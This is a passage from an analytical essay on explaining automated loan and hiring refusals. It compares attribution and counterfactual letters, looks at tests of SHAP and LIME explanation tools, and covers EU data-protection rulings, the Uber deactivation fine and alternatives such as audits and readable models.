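Instead of picking one person for comparison, a lender can average over everyone who only just passed. If half of them resemble the third row and half the fourth, the applicant gets −50 for missed payments and −40 for years in job. If three-quarters resemble the fourth row, she gets −25 for missed payments and −65 for years in job, so the main reason for refusing her depends on who else applied. Averaging over all applicants has another weakness, because it includes people the lender refused. If most applicants had records like hers, she would be close to average on everything, and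 the lender would find hardly any reasons in the scores for refusing her.

Applicants who were only just approved seem the best baseline for a refusal letter, because comparing a refused applicant with them shows what separated her from approval. Whatever baseline the lender uses, it ought to choose it before seeing the results and describe it in the letter. Otherwise it could try several baselines and send the least awkward reasons.

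### Two letters for the same refusal

With the original baseline, an attribution letter could read:

> We have refused your loan application. You scored 470 points, and we require 560. We used your income (30,000), your time in your job (one year) and your missed payments (two). Compared with an applicant who earns 50,000, has been in their job for five years and missed no payments, you lost 120 points for missed payments, 40 for time in your job and 20 for income.

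A counterfactual letter could read:

> We have refused your loan application. You scored 470 points, and we require 560. With no missed payments, you would have scored 570, and we would have approved the loan. We would also have approved it if you had been in your job for ten years, or if you had missed only one payment and been in your job for five years.

The applicant could easily take the reasons in the attribution letter as advice and look for a better-paid job, but a higher income would not change her score while she has two missed payments on her record.

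The counterfactual letter leaves out income, so she doesn't learn from it that the lender used her income. The lender could prevent both misunderstandings by adding this sentence to either letter: "A higher income would not have changed this result while you had two missed payments."

A US lender could send much less than either letter. It could list missed payments, length of employment and income without any numbers, and it wouldn't have to say whether each figure was too high or too low. She could guess that one year in a job is too short, but she might well guess wrong about something like the number of her credit accounts.

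### The letters and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The CJEU requires a controller to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how.

The attribution letter clearly shows which data the lender used. It lists all three features with their recorded values, so the applicant can spot a mistake. This works only because the list is complete. If the lender had sent just the top two reasons, she would not have known that it used her income. If a model uses hundreds of features, a letter that gives four principal reasons may satisfy US law and still leave out most of the data. A lender in the EU could solve this by listing the data, or at least the kinds of data, separately from the reasons.

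The letter is weaker on how the lender used the data. The credit model calculates 470 from the applicant's own figures, without comparing her with anybody. The 120 points depend on a baseline that is part of the explanation, so they don't appear in the lender's procedure. They still describe it fairly because the letter makes the comparison clear. The letter also doesn't show that the effect of income depends on missed payments. For a model this small, though not for a network with millions of weights, the lender could add that each year in the job is worth ten points and that a missed payment lowers the score more at a higher income.

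The counterfactual letter contains what the Court suggested could be appropriate, namely how far different data would have changed the result. But it reveals little about the procedure. Imagine another lender that ignores income and uses the formula

score = 560 + 10 · years in job − 50 · missed payments

It would also give the applicant 470 points. She would get 570 with no missed payments, 560 with ten years in the job, and 560 with one missed payment and five years in the job. This lender could send the same counterfactual letter, word for word, even though it used different data. Its attribution letter would differ because income would have a score of zero.

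An EU lender would therefore be safer sending a letter that lists the data used, explains how each item affected the decision, and gives a few changes that would have led to approval. The letter would still be short for the credit model, but a national court might not find it sufficient.

### Tests of explanation tools on credit models

A letter can't be more accurate than the scores it is based on. In its 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reminded US lenders to validate their explanation methods, especially methods that approximate a complex model, but it didn't specify how. Blattner and colleagues designed tests for this purpose.

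They trained four models on a US credit bureau's records from 2009 to 2017, ranging from a logistic regression, a simple formula that many lenders already use, to a neural network with hundreds of features. Some companies that sell explanation tools to lenders also supplied models. The researchers then selected 3,000 credit card applicants to whom one of the models gave a more than 10% chance of default, which the study treated as a refusal. Five companies named the four features that did most to cause each refusal. The researchers did the same with four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME.

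Nobody knew the true reasons for these refusals, so the researchers used two indirect tests:

- Nearest neighbour: find another applicant who closely matches the refused one on the four features, and check whether the model refuses that person too. If it doesn't, something other than the four features must have mattered.
- Perturbation: improve each of the four features and measure how far the predicted risk of default falls. Then compare this with the effect of improving random features, or features closely correlated with the chosen ones.

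The tests complement each other. A feature that the model ignores can pass the nearest-neighbour test if it is strongly correlated with features the model uses, but changing it in the perturbation test would not affect the model's output.

The tools that did well on both simple and complex models all used SHAP and picked the features that raised the predicted risk most. Tools that used LIME, or that ranked SHAP values by size regardless of sign, did well on simple models but poorly on complex ones. Some tools did no better than choosing features at random.

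The third row of the baseline table shows why the sign matters. If the lender ranked those scores by size alone, it would list years in job as the second reason for the refusal, even though the applicant's one year had earned her 10 points. This mistake is easy to notice in a model with three features, but in a model with hundreds, several of the top four "reasons" could be features that helped her.

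The most accurate tools also agreed with one another fairly well. They disagreed more on complex models, but most of the disagreements disappeared when Blattner and colleagues grouped related features, such as different measures of late mortgage payments. This is good evidence for grouping features before ranking them, since two tools that name different kinds of late payment would lead to the same reason in a letter.

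In a second task, the companies looked for changes, ideally no more than four, that could get each refused person approved within a year. One company took the changeable features with the most harmful SHAP values and improved them all by equal steps until the model approved the person or the changes became larger than any in the data. Another looked for a group of approved people whose records the refused person could most plausibly match. Two others used algorithms that search for counterfactuals directly.

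The companies did this better for simple models. For complex ones, the proposed changes often didn't get the person approved unless the researchers allowed many changes or impractically large ones. Each feature in a complex model has only a small effect, so even the four most harmful ones may account for little of the refusal. The data also can't show what else will change when someone follows the advice. A person told to pay off a credit card may do it with a personal loan, which then counts against her. The gap between a reason and useful advice therefore extends beyond the credit model.

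These tests cover only part of the process from model to letter. The credit bureau had masked the names of some features, so Blattner and colleagues couldn't test how well lenders turn features into plain reasons, and no applicant read a letter. Their results show that some tools are better than others and better than chance, but they can't establish that the four features were the true main reasons. The models had also gone through much less testing and revision than a lender's own models would.

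### What legal experts made of the explanations

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) asked legal experts who know the GDPR well whether explanations like these would satisfy it. The researchers contacted about thirty experts, received nine completed questionnaires and held six interviews. In the questionnaire, the experts took the role of an in-house legal adviser at a bank that had refused a customer a loan. The bank's model was an ensemble of decision trees trained on German credit data.

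Every expert saw a plot of the features that mattered most to the model overall (global SHAP), and two of three explanations of the customer's own refusal:

- Local SHAP: plots of the customer's attribution scores.
- DiCE: a table with two altered versions of the customer's data that the model would have approved.
- LORE: one rule that led to the refusal and another that would have led to approval.

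| Explanation | Experts who judged it | Does it let the customer contest the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | No |
| Local SHAP | 8 | Opinion evenly divided |
| DiCE | 6 | Yes, by a small majority |
| LORE | 4 | Half answered no, half were undecided |

The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. They preferred explanations of the individual decision to the global plot, which contained nothing about the customer. One suspected the global plot was misleading because it made moving money from a savings to a checking account look helpful. Income causes the same confusion in the attribution letter, where a reason for the decision can be mistaken for advice.

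One expert thought local SHAP would let customers contest the decision even if they didn't understand the explanation, because they would know where to ask further questions. Another thought the DiCE table would please customers by showing them how to improve, but did not find it helpful for judging whether the bank had discriminated. Most experts considered both methods inadequate for checking whether a decision was lawful and fair.

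Several experts wanted plain text instead of plots, and a lender would normally send text anyway. The letters above would resolve that complaint but not the one about missing information, because neither letter shows whether the lender treats similar people alike.

The answers were not noticeably different when the model had been wrong about the customer. That seems reasonable, because a bank that has just refused a loan can't know whether the customer would have repaid it.

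In the questionnaires, the experts saw no conflict between the bank's interests and the customer's in giving these explanations. In the interviews, opinions differed, and one expert saw "conflicts in many dimensions". State and colleagues had assumed that the bank would explain its model truthfully. The more sceptical experts had reason for concern, because even a truthful bank can choose among baselines, as the credit model shows.

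State and colleagues collected four to nine opinions on each method, which can show what experts may object to but not how common each view is, and they don't claim otherwise. They designed the study before the CJEU ruled in the Dun & Bradstreet case, so the experts weren't applying the standard that controllers must meet now. The experts' slight preference for DiCE does fit the Court's later suggestion to provide counterfactual information.

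### What the scores leave out

Areas of law other than data protection can require explanations too. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) also examine fiduciary duties and the rules on product safety and liability, mainly in European and German law. They conclude that each area needs explanations with different properties and that current methods don't fully provide them. The methods fall short mainly in correctness and in estimating how confident one can be in an explanation.

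Neither letter includes a confidence estimate. The scores for the credit model are exact, but for a large model a lender may have to estimate them from a sample. If two features get −41 and −40, and each estimate is typically off by three points, the order of the two reasons depends on chance, and so does which one the applicant hears if the lender gives only one. The lender could use an exact method where one exists, take more samples, or present the two reasons as equally important.

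Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that even a perfect technical explanation would not be enough. He thinks applicants tend to get either too little information or formulas and weights they can't connect to their own situation. In his view, the right to an explanation should also include a legal justification of the decision. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive, for example, requires lenders to assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information that is necessary and proportionate for the loan. On Górski's reading, a lender that deducted 40 points because an applicant had only been in their job a short time would have to show why that matters for repaying this loan.

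That would give the applicant something to dispute that neither letter contains. But a lender could write a respectable justification for almost any refusal, including one its model reached for other reasons. The justification is useful to her only if it addresses the features the model actually used, and for a complex model the lender still needs something like attribution scores to identify them.

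## What an explanation can and cannot do for the person affected

A lender's letter that includes attributions and counterfactuals may be enough for a refused applicant to understand the refusal or plan her next application. Contesting the refusal is much harder, because she has to show that the lender was wrong about her.

Recourse and contestation also need different facts. Huang and co-author Thomas Grote point out that recourse concerns features a person can change, such as her debts, while a complaint of discrimination usually concerns features she can't, such as her race or age, so one counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes. The lender's interests also differ, because it loses little by telling her how to qualify next time but may lose her trust or face a claim if she finds an error.

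### The case for explanation as a remedy

Wachter and colleagues argued that counterfactuals help people contest decisions by showing them which facts decided the outcome. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) describes how this might work. A person who can't inspect the model can still compare the explanation with what she knows about the world. If it defies common sense, as in the earlier case where asking for a larger loan raised an applicant's chances, she has reason to think something is wrong.

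The case of Kyle Behm shows how much an explanation can contribute to a discrimination claim. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs, and employers' software rejected him because of his results in a personality test. The rejections led to a lawsuit. Huang and Grote note that he could hardly have had a case unless a better test result would have got him an interview, and a counterfactual can reveal whether it would have. He would also have had to show that his illness had lowered his result but didn't affect his work. Reports from his earlier jobs supported the claim about his work, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might have no such reports.

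Huang and Grote therefore distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review of a decision from evidence strong enough to overturn it. An explanation can often provide the first kind. Freiesleben and colleagues formally analyze whether it can also provide the second.

### What an odd explanation proves

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a lender by its own policy, which is to approve people whose chance of repaying is above a threshold τ:

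- The lender ought to approve if p(x) > τ.
- The lender actually approves if p̂(x̃) > τ.

Here x is the applicant's true data, x̃ is the data on file, p(x) is the true probability that someone with data x repays, and p̂ is the model's estimate. The lender has wrongly refused her if p(x) is above τ but p̂(x̃) is not.

They then assume that her common sense is correct and ask what follows if an explanation contradicts it.

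| Explanation | Common-sense rule it can contradict | The most that the conflict proves |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | A higher income, all else equal, should not lower the chance of repayment | The model's estimate is wrong somewhere near the applicant |
| Counterfactual | Two nearly identical applicants should get the same decision | The lender's decision would be wrong somewhere near the applicant |
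| Anchor | Certain facts are enough to justify approval | The lender's decision would be wrong somewhere near the applicant |

A model can be wrong about people with incomes near an applicant's and still be right about the applicant. Suppose the true chance of repayment rises from 20% at an income of 25,000 to 40% at 35,000, while the model's estimate falls from 40% to 20% over the same range. LIME gives income a negative weight, although the true relationship is positive. At the applicant's income of 30,000, both the true chance and the estimate are 30%. The lender requires 50%, which nobody in this range reaches on either figure, so it was right to refuse her, though the developer should still repair the model.

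Even proving that the model is inaccurate on cases similar to the person's requires LIME to fit the model well. LIME's mean squared error must be smaller than the variance that the suspicious weight alone produces in the output of its formula. Otherwise, the weight may result from LIME's poor fit rather than from the model.

Freiesleben and colleagues give an example of a counterfactual explanation from German credit data. A decision tree refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. If both requests deserve the same answer, one of the decisions is wrong. But the wrong one could be the approval, and the lender could then reply that it should have refused both. The researchers had deliberately let the tree overfit. It was right on 68% of the test cases, while approving everybody would have been right on about 70%. The argument doesn't depend on the tree's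 accuracy, but few lenders would use such a poor model.

A close counterfactual does not necessarily reveal an error. Every threshold separates some people who are almost identical. The small credit model, for example, has to refuse an applicant with 559 points and approve one with 560.

An Anchor is a rule that gives conditions under which the model almost always makes the same decision for similar people. In another example, a simpler tree refused everyone who had a certain checking-account status and wanted a loan of 32 months or more. The researchers compared this with a common-sense rule that people with enough savings should get such a loan. Ten applicants in the training data met both rules' conditions. If the common-sense rule is correct, the tree was wrong to refuse those ten.

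The limit stated for Anchors doesn't hold if the applicant herself meets the conditions of a correct rule, because then her own refusal is wrong, not just a decision on a case near hers. The person in the counterexample that Freiesleben and colleagues use to show the limit doesn't meet the rule's conditions. But an applicant who does meet them can prove the error from the rule and her own data, without an Anchor or any other explanation of the model.

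Freiesleben and colleagues discuss Shapley values only in a footnote. They consider a version that compares the applicant with counterfactuals and find it inadequate even for detecting a nearby inaccuracy, because it relies heavily on the model's outputs for people unlike her. The impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods supports this objection, but a baseline close to the applicant weakens it. A Shapley value is an average of changes in the model's output, so if it has the wrong sign, at least one of those changes must too. When all the combinations of her feature values and the baseline's are close to her, a wrong sign proves that the model is inaccurate somewhere nearby. LIME can prove no more than this, and neither method shows that her refusal was wrong.

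### Discrimination is different

These results concern accuracy, and Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside. A person who would have got an interview if she had been white doesn't have to prove she was the best candidate. Huang and Grote argue that this counterfactual can be enough for her to demand a new decision, even if race wasn't the main reason and a smaller change to some other feature would also have got her the interview.

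Choosing the right counterfactual is difficult. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. Testing one feature at a time would miss this. With ten possibly forbidden features and one alternative value for each, there are 1,023 combinations to check. Changing only the recorded race would also miss discrimination by a model that uses the postcode as a proxy for race.

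Counterfactuals can also sometimes show that a model fits a particular person poorly. In another example from Huang and Grote, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and that he wouldn't be if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the prediction is reasonable in general. But this patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the usual reason doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual helps him only if he knows how vegan diets and thalassemia affect iron levels, and that the prediction makes sense because of low iron.

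### Evidence that can reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. One is disagreement between equally good models. A lender could usually have trained many models that do about equally well on test data, because developers make some choices arbitrarily, such as the random numbers that start the training. Suppose it trains 20 such models, and 14 refuse the applicant while 6 approve her. If she should get the loan, 14 models are wrong about her. If she shouldn't, 6 are wrong. The estimated lower bound on the chance of error is therefore

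min(14/20, 6/20) = 0.30

This bound applies to a model drawn at random from the lender's training process. It assumes that her data are correct, that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it used, and that the lender chose the 20 models at random without regard to her case. With only 20 models, the estimate is typically off by about 0.10 and on average too low.

The bound of 0.30 applies before anybody knows what the lender's model decided, so it doesn't mean that her refusal has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. If refusing her is right, only the six models that would have approved her are wrong, and the lender made no mistake. A 14 to 6 split is a good reason for somebody to review her case, but it doesn't establish what they should decide. If all 20 models refuse her, the bound is zero, but they may still all be wrong because they learned from the same records.

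The applicant has stronger evidence against the decision if it was based on wrong data. Suppose one of her two missed payments belongs to somebody with the same name. Correcting the record raises her score from 470 to 520, which is still too low. If neither payment is hers, she scores 570 and the lender should approve the loan. This argument assumes that the model is right about the corrected data, but a lender that still uses the model can hardly deny that.

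The remaining kind of evidence concerns something the model doesn't consider. A student whose work is flagged by cheating-detection software can produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The loan applicant might prove that she was in hospital when she missed both payments. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that decision makers should use all the available evidence. They offer a proof that extra evidence never makes decisions wrong more often on average, provided the lender estimates every probability perfectly.

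That proof works only if the threshold is 50%. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment, and 200 applicants each have an 85% chance on the evidence it holds. It approves them all, and 30 default. With more evidence, the lender might have been able to divide them into 100 people with a 95% chance and 100 with a 75% chance, and it would have refused the second group. Five of the people it approved would have defaulted, and 75 of those it refused would have repaid, so the extra evidence would have raised the number of wrong decisions from 30 to 80. The lender would still have been better off, because a threshold of 80% treats a default as four times as costly as turning away a good customer.

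If the lender has already refused the applicant, she still has reason to submit her hospital records, because they can't make the decision worse. But she can't rely on a general promise of fewer errors. The lender also has no model of how hospital stays affect repayment, so she has to persuade a person.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people rights to this evidence, since it lets them express their point of view and under its preamble controllers should correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. The argument is strongest for personal data and new evidence. Reading the GDPR as granting access to 20 alternative models is much bolder, and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which requires an account of the procedure actually applied, doesn't mention such access.

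### Justifying a decision instead of describing a computation

Górski, who wants lenders to give a legal justification for their refusals, distinguishes how someone reached a conclusion from the reasons that support it. A judge has to state the facts and the law and connect them by argument, but nobody expects her to report which of her neurons fired. In his view, technical explanations give the applicant something like that report, because they describe how the decision was produced and not the reasons that justify it.

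Górski also compares a credit score with an expert's testimony. A Polish court may reject an expert's opinion, and if it accepts one, it can't justify its judgment just by saying that the expert had decided. A bank that relies on a score should likewise explain why the score supports refusing this particular applicant. He thinks the bank would need to do this even if the model were readable, because most applicants would struggle to interpret its formula.

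The comparison with a judge leaves out appeals, which are an important protection. A losing party can take the judge's reasons to a higher court, which can reject them and change the result. A lender's reasons don't offer that protection unless somebody independent examines them. A credit model has one advantage over a judge, because an examiner can test whether a stated reason made any difference. If the lender says it refused the applicant because of her short time in the job, the examiner can enter a longer time and run the model again.

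### The lender chooses the explanation

Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the lender wants to correct its mistakes. They acknowledge that the two sides have opposing interests in many disputes, as Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. The lender selects the model, the explanation method and its settings, and the applicant sees only the result. She can't check that result against a single correct explanation, because a complex model doesn't have one. As the refusal letters showed, a different baseline can make years in job the main reason for the same refusal. A company can also produce explanations that hide what its model uses.

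Counterfactuals leave the same room for choice, because many different changes could have reversed a single refusal. An employer whose model rejected an applicant partly because of her race could truthfully tell her that she would have got the job with a PhD. Huang and Grote reject the suggestion that employers should always give the explanation that best shows why the model decided as it did. That explanation may leave out race if other factors mattered more, yet she can object if race made any difference. They would instead let her ask the questions.

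An outside body could reduce the conflict by choosing the method and the baseline in advance. It would still need access to the model to check that the company had used them, and with that access it could test the model directly.

### The fine against Uber

An explanation is also of little use if nobody is willing or able to change the decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for decisions about its drivers. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

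The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022. According to the authority, software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud and permanently deactivated those of drivers with persistently low ratings. *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives two examples of suspected fraud: taking detours to raise the fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Drivers couldn't earn money through Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

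The authority found two violations. Uber had made fully automated decisions with serious effects, in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR, and it hadn't told drivers enough about them. Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* adds that, in the authority's view, a human review counts only if it is effective and can change the outcome, and Uber's did not meet that standard.

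Uber disputes this account. It says that the suspensions were usually brief, that drivers could challenge them, and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation. It also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966m for automating driver suspensions*. That figure excludes drivers suspended on suspicion of fraud. Uber has appealed, and the EDPB's summary of 8 October 2026 records no final ruling and notes that Uber has stopped the practices.

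If the findings survive the appeal, they show why notice and human review matter separately from the quality of an explanation. A driver who doesn't know that software suspended him may not realise he has a right to contest the decision. Even if Uber had told him it suspected a detour, he would have needed somebody who could consider his answer, such as proof of a closed road, and restore his account. The authority could also find a violation without establishing whether the fraud software was right about any particular driver.

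### The burden on the person harmed

In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale (2017) doubt that a right to an explanation is the remedy most people need. Such a right helps only someone who suspects a problem, asks for the information, understands it and has the time and money to pursue a complaint. People harmed by an automated decision often meet none of these conditions. Edwards and Veale therefore put more hope in duties that apply before anybody complains, such as assessing a system's risks in advance and designing it to protect people's data.

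The Uber case supports much of their argument. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, dates the original complaint to 2020, six years before the fine. A human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, had to bring the complaint on the drivers' behalf. The fine doesn't compensate the drivers, and a Swiss digital-rights group, PersonalData.IO, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

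But individual rights also helped start the case. Formosa Deportiva reports that PersonalData.IO had helped French drivers seek data about the decisions that affected their work, which eventually led to the Dutch investigation. A request that is useless to one driver can become evidence when an organisation collects many. This is a good reason to keep the individual right while relying less on each person to enforce it alone.

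### Alternatives to explanation

Checking the data is the simplest alternative and often the most useful. Huang and Grote describe a bank that refuses a woman a mortgage because its records wrongly show that she has a high debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would reveal the error only if it happened to mention that ratio. The bank could instead send her its record and ask her to confirm it, which requires no knowledge of the model. She might still miss the error, because people overlook mistakes and may not know how the bank calculated a figure, so Huang and Grote are too optimistic when they say that this check guarantees that any error will come to light.

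To learn whether a correction matters, she needs to try other inputs. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend letting people run the model on a limited number of alternatives, and Huang and Grote propose much the same. This takes the choice of counterfactual away from the lender. The number of attempts must be limited because outsiders can use a model's answers to reconstruct it or to infer sensitive information. Someone who knew the form of the small credit model's formula could recover all five of its numbers from five well-chosen scores. Many applicants also wouldn't know what to try, so Huang and Grote suggest case workers who know the law and the model. That would help people who can't afford a lawyer, but it is expensive, and a case worker employed by the lender would have the same conflict of interest.

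Of these measures, only human review can take the hospital records into account. The reviewer needs information beyond the score and the authority to reverse the decision. Someone who sees only the three features and the 470 points has little reason to depart from the model. Górski recalls the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials relied on opaque risk assessments that contributed to discrimination against families. Human involvement did not protect those families when officials deferred to the computer.

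Outside auditors can find faults that no individual could detect, because they can examine many decisions. They can compare error rates between groups, test whether similar people get similar results and check whether the lender's letters describe its model correctly. The lender or the public pays for this, not the person harmed. But an audit that finds the model accurate for 95% of applicants doesn't help someone in the other 5%. Huang and Grote also object that replacing explanations with audits would leave people no part in decisions about their own lives. Audits and individual challenges deal with different errors, so a legal system has reason to provide both.

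Rudin's proposal to use readable models would remove the lender's choice of explanation method and baseline. If the letter included the credit model's formula, the applicant or an adviser could calculate the 470 points, correct a missed payment and see whether the result changed, without asking the lender for access. Where a readable model predicts as well as a complex one, as Rudin found for re-arrest, a lender has little excuse for using the complex one. But the applicant couldn't learn from the formula whether a year in the job deserves ten points. Somebody would have to compare the formula with earlier borrowers' repayment records, which she doesn't have.
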